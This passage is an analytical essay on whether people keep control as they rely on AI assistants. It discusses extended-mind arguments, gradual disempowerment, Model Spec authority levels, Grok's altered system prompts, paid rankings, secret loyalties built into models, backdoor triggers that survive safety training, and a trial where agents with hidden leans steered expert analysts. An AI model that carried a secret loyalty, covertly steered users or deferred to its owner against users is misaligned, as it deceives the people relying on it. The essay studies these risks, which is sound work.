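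The gap exists even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the purchasing manager asks for hinges that cost under €2 and arrive within ten days, and 12 of the 40 firms qualify. Her instruction rules out the other 28, and the assistant picks one of the 12. She loses nothing if the 12 are equally good by her standards. But one may be the last foundry in her town, and another may have a poor safety record. She would have cared about both facts if she had known them, but she couldn't list everything she cares about in advance. The assistant has then made a choice about values, even though it appears only to have chosen a hinge supplier.

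The natural reply is that people can keep directing an assistant after the first instruction. Passi and Singh identify two ways of overseeing an agent besides auditing its work afterwards: monitoring it in real time and steering it as it goes. The manager can ask what the assistant considered when comparing the twelve firms, notice the foundry, and add a rule about local suppliers. Approval settings and the ability to undo an agent's actions also help. Over many orders, her instructions would come to cover most of what she cares about, and the assistant's own decisions would matter less and less. This is a good reply, but it gives up the original claim that choosing the goal is enough. The user also has to learn what the agent did with that goal, and the manager can only find out by looking at some of its work.

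It is also unclear how far people choose the goals themselves. In OpenAI's example, the owner of a television hadn't set out to get $300 back until the dot found the lower price. The refund was plainly in the owner's interest, but an assistant that suggests a refund can also suggest a holiday, a course or a change of career, and a user who agrees will then count as having set the goal. Defenders can point out that people have always taken goals from friends, teachers and advertisements. A borrowed goal can become someone's own if they would keep it after learning where it came from and what the alternatives were. The refund meets that standard, because the owner would still want it. Researchers could ask people whether they would keep their larger goals too.

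### Thinking with outside aids

The worry about borrowed goals assumes a clear line between a person's own thinking and the help they get. Some philosophers deny that there is one. *Extended active inference* sets out Andy Clark and David Chalmers's parity principle, which holds that something in the outside world is part of a person's thinking if it plays a role that people would readily call thinking had it taken place in the head. Their standard example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook as other people use memory. On this view, an address in the notebook is among his beliefs even before he looks it up.

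*Enacting Media* lists reliability, trustworthiness and ready access among the conditions a tool must meet to count as part of a person's thinking. It adds that Clark has emphasised, in other writings, aids that complement what the brain and body can do on their own, which describes a chatbot better than a notebook that stands in for memory. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* observes that writing, diagrams and calculators shaped how people remember, compare and decide long before chatbots existed. When a student sets a goal and writes a prompt, and the answer leads her to reframe the problem, the thinking is spread across her and the assistant. If human minds have always worked this way, relying heavily on an assistant gives up no more control than relying heavily on pen and paper.

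The comparison with Otto is weaker than it first looks, though. Otto wrote the entries in his notebook. Unlike the notebook, an assistant can add an address, rank one museum above another or change overnight when its manufacturer issues an update. A bad assistant can also satisfy the condition of trust, since Otto would rely just as readily on a notebook that someone had forged.

Defenders can accept this and still keep most of their position. People think with many things they didn't write, including textbooks, timetables and their native language. The comparison does show that the conditions for counting an assistant as part of someone's mind have to be demanding. An assistant that changes without its user noticing isn't reliable in the relevant sense, so people should treat it as an outside adviser. If an assistant does become part of someone's mind, tampering with it is much worse than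 altering a product. The extended-mind argument then supports strong legal protection for users, more than most now have.

A further objection is that people may extend the machine's thinking. Clark holds that even when thinking spreads beyond the body, the living organism, and especially its brain, remains at the core. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this with the idea of "human-extended machine cognition", in which the machine is at the centre and people are among the resources it uses. This description is now plausible, since when a dot arranges dinner for someone working late, the user contributes little more than a tap.

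Clark's wording leaves room for such a change, since he calls the brain "currently" the most active element. But the amount of activity is a poor measure of control. A calculator does nearly all the arithmetic in an engineer's office without controlling any of it. Control depends on whether the system would have done something else if the person had wanted something else. The dinner passes that test if the user could as easily have asked for a third meal or rejected the idea altogether. So the philosophy shows that people can rely on an assistant and still be in charge, and that how much they rely on it proves little, but it can't show that any particular user is in charge.

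### Honest advisers

Assistants that were honest, competent and loyal to their users could warn people who were losing control. Kulveit and his co-authors deny that this would be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and readers disputed the point at length in online discussions of the paper.

One critic argued that owners thinking of letting AI run their company would ask their own AI advisers what would happen under various arrangements, and would reject any arrangement predicted to leave them powerless. The owners wouldn't need to be public-spirited or coordinate with anyone, because wanting to keep their own power would be enough. Shareholders and citizens would vote for the same reason. If a few organisations escaped the control of the people responsible for them, everyone else's advisers would notice, and the courts could deal with those organisations. The critic found it hard to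 believe that powerful people would lose everything because they had failed to ask their advisers about the risk.

Ordinary users could do something similar. The purchasing manager could ask her assistant every few months which decisions she no longer really makes and which suppliers it has stopped showing her.

Another critic thought that corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction, would solve the problem. In the strong version this critic had in mind, a fully corrigible assistant behaves as a part of its user and has no separate agenda. The critic compared it to artificial legs, which let people walk where they like, rather than to bearers who carry them. This resembles the extended-mind argument, but Clark describes what tools already do, while the critic was describing something developers would have to build. The critic admitted that this kind of corrigibility was still a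 concept and far from a technical plan.

One reply from the paper's defenders was that powerful people are less free than the critics suppose. Chief executives and prime ministers spend much of their time serving their organisation's growth or survival, often without noticing any conflict with their own wishes. An honest adviser would report to someone whose job is to keep the organisation growing. Another reply was that nobody is really building such advisers, because developers train assistants on ratings and written specifications, which doesn't make each one loyal to a single user.

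The most important reply concerned a hypothetical competition between two teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but adds that the people must stay in charge. If the more powerful team survives, A should win, and its people will no longer be in charge. Each member of B may have an honest adviser, whose advice may be that they will lose if they stay in charge.

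The critic answered that people could stay in charge without much competitive disadvantage. B's AI could compete exactly as A's does and defer to people only about how to use what it wins. The critic supported this with simple arithmetic. Suppose two AI companies start roughly level, with B's lead over A equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three. If making its AI loyal causes no delay, B wins about half the time. Now suppose B must pause for a month to make its AI loyal, and the attempt works half the time. B then wins only if its lead was more than a month, which happens in one case out of three. B therefore wins with its people still in charge in one case out of six.

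That is a large loss, but it happens once. If B had to pause for another month with every new generation of AI, three pauses would use up even its biggest possible starting lead. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether keeping AI loyal sets developers back once or repeatedly. Nobody has yet built AI that would settle this. The example also assumes that the winner takes everything, which the critic doubted and which isn't true of most markets.

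One of Kulveit's co-authors made the related point that an adviser loyal to one person doesn't change the incentives everyone faces. Several countries in an arms race might each have a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a way out, but they might also race to make binding threats first, or reject a settlement because each fears losing power under it later. The co-author was unsure which would happen, and said it depends on whether problems of cooperation get easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent. There is some reason for optimism, because cheap and honest advisers could find and check agreements that people now miss. But people also fail to cooperate even when they all understand the problem.

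Even if the critics are right, their conclusion offers less than most of the billion people who use chatbots would want. The first critic argued that some people would keep power, but accepted that a small group might seize it or that most people might lose their jobs. The argument also depends on people asking for the warning and acting on it. Misled Claude users gave favourable ratings, which suggests that the people who most need a warning may see no reason to ask for one.

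### Law, property and a peaceful loss of power

People may be safe even if they couldn't win a contest of power. The rest of society could already overpower any individual and take her house, but she doesn't worry about this because courts and police protect her. A defender of this argument, responding to Kulveit and his co-authors, suggested that law could protect people in the same way if AI systems became the most capable actors. People wouldn't need to sell their labour either, because they could live on property that AI makes more productive, much as retired people live on savings, pensions and investments.

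One objection is that AI systems might manage capital better than people do and end up owning nearly all of it. Suppose people own 90% of all capital and earn 5% a year on it, AI systems own 10% and earn 8%, and both reinvest everything. People would own half of all capital after 78 years and a tenth after another 78. But their wealth would also grow about 45-fold in the first 78 years. The defender expects people to become much richer and much less important in this way, and doesn't regret it.

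The example is simplified in ways that favor each side. People spend part of what they earn, so their share would shrink faster than the example shows. But they could hire AI to manage their money and get the higher return themselves, and AI systems can accumulate capital only if the law lets them own it.

Explaining why the law would hold is harder. Another reader objected that chimpanzees couldn't have passed a law to keep people out of their forests. Defenders can answer that people, unlike the chimpanzees, already have courts, contracts and property registers as AI systems arrive. The powerful also need these to deal with one another, and a precedent for robbing the weak might make everyone's property less safe.

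That answer has some merit, but the comparison with retired people also shows its weakness. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and retired people vote. An AI system has no such reason to protect people who have stopped working. Police officers and judges also belong to the public they protect. If AI systems took over enforcement, the law would depend on how developers had built them, so the argument from law would hold only if the argument from loyal assistants did.

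The same defender made the bolder claim that a peaceful loss of relative power need not be bad. European aristocrats lost much of their influence during the Industrial Revolution, but many of them didn't become poorer, most other people eventually became better off, and few now regret the change. AI systems might likewise prosper alongside people through trade. If they turn out to be sentient, their interests would count too, and caring only about people would be hard to justify.

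The aristocrats, however, lost power to other people, who were clearly capable of happiness. If AI systems feel nothing, they would not benefit from the power they gain. The aristocrats also kept the protection of states that still needed human workers and soldiers. And some people value having a say in the future for its own sake, so wealth would do little to make up for losing it.

Narayanan would reject the claim outright. He thinks that a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, however well the systems behaved. He wants people to stay in charge, while the defender of property rights argues that law and property could keep people safe and prosperous even if they were no longer in charge. That argument gives people less reason to fear losing control, but it doesn't suggest that they will keep it.

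### What would count against the view

Wider use of assistants wouldn't count against any of these arguments, since they all allow for it, and neither would a more capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that a breakthrough shouldn't lower anyone's confidence in their framework and a disappointing model shouldn't raise it. They accept that many readers find the thesis almost tautological, which is a warning sign in a theory that people hope to test.

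People who hold this view have made some predictions that could fail. One is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If it did so outside the laboratory, users could no longer rely on their own judgement to protect them. Their account of institutions would be in doubt if doctors, lawyers and managers routinely signed work they couldn't explain, and courts and employers stopped holding them responsible. It would be in greater doubt if organisations that kept people able to refuse a recommendation consistently lost out to those that didn't.

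The argument from goals would be weakened if people's aims moved towards whatever their assistants suggested, and people disowned those aims on learning where they came from. The extended mind argument would be weakened if an assistant's slant could change while its users went on trusting it as before, because a notebook that someone else can rewrite unnoticed is no longer Otto's. Honest advisers would have failed if people ignored their clear warnings, or understood them but could not act because of competition. Evidence against the argument from law would be governments and companies neglecting the legal rights of people whose work they no longer need. This could appear in one industry or region long before AI systems were powerful enough to threaten everyone.

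## The view that control passes to those who tune the assistants

Some observers think people still control AI assistants, but that this control increasingly belongs to the companies that build them and the governments that regulate those companies. On this view, a slant in an assistant's advice, like a slant in a newspaper, often serves somebody's interests. When a purchasing manager approves an assistant's ranking of hinge suppliers without checking it, whoever set the ranking criteria gains the control she gave up.

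### Who can overrule the user

OpenAI openly ranks users below itself and developers. The October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come from the Spec itself, and nothing in a conversation can override them. OpenAI's system-level instructions rank next, followed by those of developers (the businesses that build products on its models) and then those of users. Guidelines rank lowest, and users can change them without mentioning them. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly allows swearing. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about system or developer messages, and that a developer's goals may differ from the user's.

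The October 2026 revision kept this order. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

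There are good reasons to rank users below others. Nobody should be able to talk a model out of its rules on biological weapons, and a bank may reasonably want its assistant to stick to banking. But a company can use the same authority for purposes its users would reject, and those users may not find out.

### Training and hidden instructions

A company shapes an assistant most when it decides what to reward in training. LawZero's *Are you the customer, or the product?* argues that even paying subscribers can end up serving the company's interests, because developers train on their reactions, including whether they kept talking or came back the next day. In LawZero's example, a user who has made money trading shares for three months wants to quit their job and trade full time. An assistant trained to keep people talking offers a daily check-in, while one trained to give pleasing answers praises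 the user's instincts. A useful assistant points out that three months is too short to tell skill from luck, and asks about savings and losses.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT much more flattering, and explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The company hadn't meant to flatter users into bad decisions, but its choice to rely on that feedback had caused the problem. Users could complain about the update but couldn't remove it themselves.

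A company can change an assistant faster by editing its instructions than by training it again. Those instructions go in the system prompt, text that the company places before the user's first message and that users usually can't see. Changing it takes minutes and can affect every conversation at once. The clearest examples come from Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok also answers questions publicly on Musk's social network X.

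In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or President Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about other things, such as baseball. xAI said that someone, whom it didn't name, had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, require review of changes and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

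The third episode came in July, when xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed a code update that had been active for 16 hours. It said the update included instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, which led Grok to echo extremist posts. xAI said the underlying model wasn't at fault.

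These episodes show that a few lines of text can change what an assistant tells a very large audience within hours. They don't show that Musk ordered any of the changes. Those in February and May fit his interests or public statements, but xAI attributed both to staff acting without permission. If that is true, it is still worrying that one employee could change the assistant's political answers. All three changes were crude enough for users to notice quickly.

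Governments can also influence how assistants are tuned by giving orders to companies. China's rules for generative AI services have required providers to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023. In July 2025 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The American order is far narrower because it covers only what agencies buy, not what the public may use. But a company that wants government contracts may find it easier to tune one model for everyone.

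### Rankings, advertisements and commissions

An assistant's owner can influence a user's choice without changing any facts in the answer, by deciding which options come first. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* describes a hypothetical user, Layla, who signs up for a boxing class. Her assistant suggests equipment that fits her budget and will arrive on time. Everything it tells her may be true, but she wonders whether these are good products or just the advertised ones. She is short of time and the reviews look positive, so she buys them.

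OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheap Go plan. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the ad service, which was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence answers. It labels the ads, keeps them visually separate from answers and gives advertisers only aggregate figures such as views and clicks. During the test it also barred ads near topics such as health and politics. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day. But OpenAI uses the current conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads to decide which ad a person sees.

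EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ads are chosen and placed separately from the system that writes the answer. Software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, and uses them to find possible ads. A language model nominates candidates, further checks remove unsuitable ones, and an auction settles placement and price. The winning ad appears below the reply with a neutral introduction written by another model. If the process works as described, a hinge maker can pay to appear below the manager's list of suppliers but not to be included in it.

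Critics doubt that the separation will last. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* gives the example of Google, whose search results once served users well but, it says, now serve the company better. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that advertisers will want more than a labelled box because ChatGPT's appeal lies in its personalised conversation. Digiday's *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format* reports that OpenAI job listings mention conversational ads and native ads, which resemble the material around them. The listings show only what OpenAI is considering, and even a conversational ad could be clearly labelled.

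The financial pressure is clear. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users, or at most a dollar per user per year. Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The comparison favors Meta, because Meta's figure is for a mature business in a rich country and OpenAI's is for a new one that covers many poorer countries. It still suggests how much more OpenAI might hope to earn.

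Meta plans to fund Muse differently, by charging businesses a fee when the agent helps complete a sale. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first six weeks. A quarter of them use it daily, most often for shopping, and the average purchase is over $200. Muse is expensive to run. Meta usually builds a large audience before it charges, but when asked about doing so with Muse, Mark Zuckerberg said "we are going to work on monetization somewhat sooner", according to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*.

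Suppose two pairs of headphones each cost $200, and the first is worth $230 to a particular buyer and the second $227. The first seller pays Meta a 2% fee and the second pays 5%.

| Muse recommends | Buyer's gain | Meta's fee |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | $30 | $4 |
| Second pair | $27 | $10 |

Recommending the second pair would cost the buyer $3 and earn Meta an extra $6. She would probably be happy with her headphones and never learn of the loss. Across a million such purchases, buyers would lose $3 million and Meta would gain $6 million. A single rate for every seller would remove the incentive in this example, but Meta would still earn more from higher-priced products and nothing from sellers that pay no fee.

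These fees are invented, and there is no evidence that Muse ranks products this way. Shops and travel agents have long earned commissions without cheating most of their customers. But a customer knows that a shop assistant works for the shop, whereas Meta presents Muse as working for the user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that Muse will ask before it buys anything, keep a complete record of what it has done and plans to do, and not share conversations with Meta's ad systems. It does not promise that fees won't affect Muse's recommendations.

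OpenAI's dots avoid this conflict for now because users pay for them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has told people to expect a mass-market product for billions of people someday. A free version would need another source of revenue.

### Secret loyalties

A more serious version of the concern is that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, which is the subject of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In the past, people trying to seize power needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and many others, who could refuse. If AI systems did that work, a leader might need only the systems' obedience.

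One danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe is a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve everyone as intended. Someone with enough access to a model's training, such as a company's leader or a foreign intelligence service, might build one in. The model could then behave normally through years of work in government and the armed forces, and favour that person or group only when it mattered. If AI systems helped to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on. The three researchers recommend that developers audit models for secret loyalties, prevent any small group from changing a model alone and train models to refuse to help with a coup.

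They describe a future risk, not a case that anyone has found. Part of it has some experimental support. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported that they had trained models to behave badly when a particular trigger appeared, and that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But a coup would need something closer to a loyalty that works sensibly across thousands of unforeseen situations, and that is much harder to hide than a simple response to a trigger.

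A milder loyalty might matter sooner in personal assistants. An assistant could be slightly less helpful to people drafting complaints about its owner, or slightly more favorable to the owner's preferred candidate. This would fall far short of a coup and require much less of the model.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made public commitments against much of this. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) says models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". The October 2025 edition adds that OpenAI will not let anyone use its models to manipulate people, undermine human autonomy or erode civic participation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects concentrating control of AI in the hands of a few. The October 2026 edition makes human agency one of its five values, meaning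 that people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves should be strengthened.

In the 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI promised to tell users about important rules behind a model's behaviour, but only in its own consumer products such as ChatGPT. It encouraged other developers to do the same but did not require it. It also said that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec. As models do more, written rules will cover a smaller part of what they do. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* therefore asks models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, and that judgement comes from training that OpenAI controls.

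In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to protect people's independent thinking, partly because an assistant that talks to so many people could affect public opinion much more than any individual who nudged others towards their own views. To help Claude recognise manipulation, Anthropic tells it that something has probably gone wrong if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to take part in an illegitimate seizure of control, as a soldier or official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

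This last commitment directly addresses the worry about owners, but Anthropic writes the constitution and trains Claude to follow it. Leaders who wanted a more obedient model could change both the document and the training. The promise would then restrain them mainly through employees, who would have to carry out the change. Some might object or tell the press. It is also easier to hold a company to a specific public promise than to a general assurance that it means well.

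### Competition, detection and control

OpenAI relies partly on competition to protect users. In the 2025 Spec, it gives developers broad latitude, trusting that those who restrict users too much will lose out in an open market. According to the essay on Schneier's site, which is generally critical of the industry, companies that sell subscriptions will probably need users' trust. Some evidence supports this. In February 2026, as OpenAI prepared to introduce ads, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of them and advertised the difference.

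Competition works best against things users can see and dislike. It does little for the buyer who lost $3 on headphones, because she has no reason to switch. Sellers may be a better check on Muse, since a shop that drops down the rankings will notice the missing orders. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, expects some businesses to hesitate to give up their direct relationship with customers. But sellers would be defending their own sales, and a seller that gains from a biased ranking won't complain. Privacy International adds that operating system makers could give their own assistants privileged access to people's apps and data, which would make it harder for rivals to compete.

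Outsiders can detect some steering by asking an assistant the same question many times. Suppose it names a certain manufacturer first in 50% of answers, and an update raises this to 53%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 4,350 answers from before the update and as many from after it. A research group could realistically collect that many, but an individual user could not. Users caught Grok quickly because the change was large enough to notice in a handful of answers about South Africa.

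Such a test can't show why the answers changed. The manufacturer may have paid, or it may have started making better hinges. An assistant with stored information about its user may also give answers that no researcher with a new account would ever see. Published prompts let outsiders read the line about political incorrectness that xAI added in July 2025, but they don't show what a company rewarded in training or how a separate program ranks products. To find that out, auditors would need access to the company's records as well as to the assistant.

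Owners must also be able to steer their models, and developers have often failed to get the behaviour they wanted. Grok praised Hitler, which xAI had not intended. A few days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that, when asked what it thought, the model had reasoned that it should find out what the company or Musk might have said. If that is right, the model deferred to its owner without anyone having asked it to. An owner who tried to instil a subtle political slant might get a clumsy or different one.

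Commercial steering requires much less control over the model. ChatGPT's ad auction runs on ordinary software, and a company could use the same kind of software to factor each seller's fee into a product ranking. The case for this view is therefore strongest where an assistant selects from a list that its owner can sort, and weaker where the owner would have to shape what the model says about politics or morals. The view also assumes that users follow the assistant's slant, which experiments can test.

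People who hold this view, like those who think influence is accumulating in the assistants themselves, believe a user can approve a choice without really making it. Reliance also makes steering worthwhile, because a company gains little from a biased ranking if its users check every option, and much more if good advice has led them to stop checking. The two groups disagree about whether the influence is designed to benefit anyone, which affects the remedy. Disclosure rules and limits on commissions could stop a company from steering its users, but would do little about overreliance that benefits no one.

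People who hold this view, like those who think people remain in charge, believe that assistants are tools and that institutions can govern them. If a company has rigged a ranking, a court can order it to stop, and a regulator can fine it. Narayanan, who expects people to stay in charge, also warns that companies want their customers to use agents as black boxes. The two sides disagree about whose direction counts. An assistant that carries out Meta's instructions is under human control, but it doesn't meet the condition of human direction if its users' own aims would have led them elsewhere and they cannot tell.

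Owners may not keep this control either, because they use assistants too. Christiano imagined wealthy investors whose advisers deceive them about what their money achieves. An executive who asks an assistant to draft new ranking rules and approves the draft after a glance has no more control over those rules than the purchasing manager has over her list of suppliers.

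## Do people's judgements follow the assistant?

The three views differ partly over how far people's conclusions follow their assistants' recommendations, and whether people notice. Researchers can test this by giving similar people assistants that lean in opposite directions and comparing their conclusions.

### A lean set by coin flip

The most direct test, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026), gave 50 analysts a job to do with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All of them practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate a programme's effects from what would have happened anyway. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, and all had passed a test of the subject.

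Their client was an invented farming cooperative called Greenfields. It subsidised an advisory service for farmers, which about 40% of its members had joined, and the board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. The board would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3% or 4%, but hadn't said what it meant by productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could recommend anything. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

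| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how much enrolled farms and other farms changed over time | Compare the two groups directly, adjusting for known differences |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms only | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | Larger producers more heavily |

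A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. Suppose the service persuaded farmers to buy more fertiliser, which raised their yields by 6% and their costs by 4%. The service would easily pass the board's test if the analyst measured yield per hectare, which rose by 6%, but would fail if the analyst measured yield per unit of cost, which rose by only 1.9%. Yield per hectare suits a board that wants more grain, and yield per unit of cost suits one that wants more profitable farms.

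For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. A fifth coin flip determined which final recommendation it would favour. Because the agents' leans were random, any consistent difference between analysts whose agents favoured opposite options must have come from the agents.

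On the four analytical choices, the analysts picked the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its lean had no effect. The flip rate was 72 percentage points. If no analyst chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip that set the agent's lean determined the analyst's choice in 72% of cases. In the other 28%, the analyst would have picked the same option whatever the agent favoured, and the coin matched that option half the time, which adds 14 points and brings the total to 86%.

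In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), some analysts had already taken a side when an AI agent gave its view. They switched sides 60% of the time when the agent argued against them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them.

The agent's lean on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect, 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. The trial had less data on this question because each analyst made four analytical choices but only one recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues also measured how often analysts recommended a policy that their own estimate contradicted. The agent's lean raised this rate by 23 points, but the increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

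The earlier choices, though, strongly influenced what the analysts finally recommended. An analyst who has found a 6% gain has little reason to tell the board to discontinue the service, whatever the agent advises. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. For at least one kind of work, this supports Bader's claim that much of the choosing happens before anyone signs.

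### What the analysts noticed

Afterwards the analysts recalled most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick reports that none suspected someone had assigned the agent its position, and those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

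The 15% is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks. An analyst asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give a reason for choosing that measure. She probably wouldn't mention a colleague who had suggested it either. Almost half of the analysts also did not regard the recommendation as mainly theirs. The finding about confidence is more troubling. An analyst who knew that a different argument would have led her to a different measure should have been less sure of the result, but the most compliant analysts were no less sure.

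The conversations suggest how this happened. For 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. For 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent person might choose differently, so many analysts heard one good argument and moved on to the next step. The trial can't show whether they were persuaded or just went along.

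In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman described a similar effect called anchoring, in which the first figure someone hears pulls their later estimates towards it. In an experiment recounted by The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the prices swayed them as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and credited the neighbourhood, the property's features and their own judgement.

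### How far the trial reaches

The agent in the trial argued for one side. An ordinary assistant might set out both measures of productivity and ask which one the board cares about, and its flip rate could be far lower. The 72 points therefore measure the effect of an honest assistant arguing for one side, and developers can choose not to build assistants that do this.

The analysts also knew very little about farming, though they knew a great deal about statistics. An agronomist who had heard members complain about fertiliser bills all spring would have had her own reason to count costs. The purchasing manager at the furniture maker has that kind of knowledge about late hinges, which should make her harder to sway. The data were synthetic, no real board was waiting for the answer, and nearly a third of the participants had at most two years of experience in analysis. All this probably made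 the analysts easier to sway than people doing their own jobs. They were still much better equipped to question the agent than most people are when they ask a chatbot about a pension.

Another weakness is that Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register plans in advance so that they can't pick the analysis with the most striking result. It would be hard to produce a 72-point effect just by choosing among analyses, so the late registration matters mainly for the smaller results, such as the 17 points on the recommendation.

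Anthropic was studying its own product, and the result is not flattering to it, but one finding was in the agent's favour. Of the 61 analysts recruited, 11 chose to work without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses by those 11 (about six people), against 6% for the 50 who used the agent (about three people). The 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. Analysts who turn down an AI agent may differ from the rest in skill, habits or how they like to work, so the comparison can't establish that the agent prevented the errors.

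If it did, the board would have to choose between a sound analysis whose direction was decided by a coin flip and an independent one that more likely than not contains a serious mistake. Many clients would reasonably take the first. But they shouldn't have to choose, because an agent can catch a coding error without telling anyone which measure of productivity to prefer.

IT之家 reports that research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the agent swayed people in the trial, although with 50 participants the trial could have missed a moderate difference. Other studies are more encouraging about expertise. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a large American company's data-science test for job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely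 to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result.

Doctors can resist AI advice as well. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) describes an experiment in which 372 Danish general practitioners estimated the risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis changed their estimates less than a rapid test of equal value. These doctors were judging a familiar illness and had a familiar test as the alternative, nearly the opposite of the Greenfields analysts' situation. If the two sources were equally informative, the doctors were too cautious and gave the AI diagnosis too little weight. A person in charge of an assistant should be willing to change their judgement when the evidence is good.

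### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

The Greenfields analysts knew they were getting advice. A writing assistant that offers to finish a sentence influences people less obviously, because they think of themselves as writing rather than taking advice.

Researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used an assistant that suggested how to continue and secretly favoured one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone, and an assistant that opposed social media had a similar effect in the other direction. A survey afterwards showed that the opinions of people who used an assistant had also moved towards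 the side it favoured.

The researchers thought the shift was probably temporary and no larger than the effect advertising ordinarily has on people. They still invited the participants back for a debriefing that explained what had happened, and 1,469 people from the experiment and its pilots completed it.

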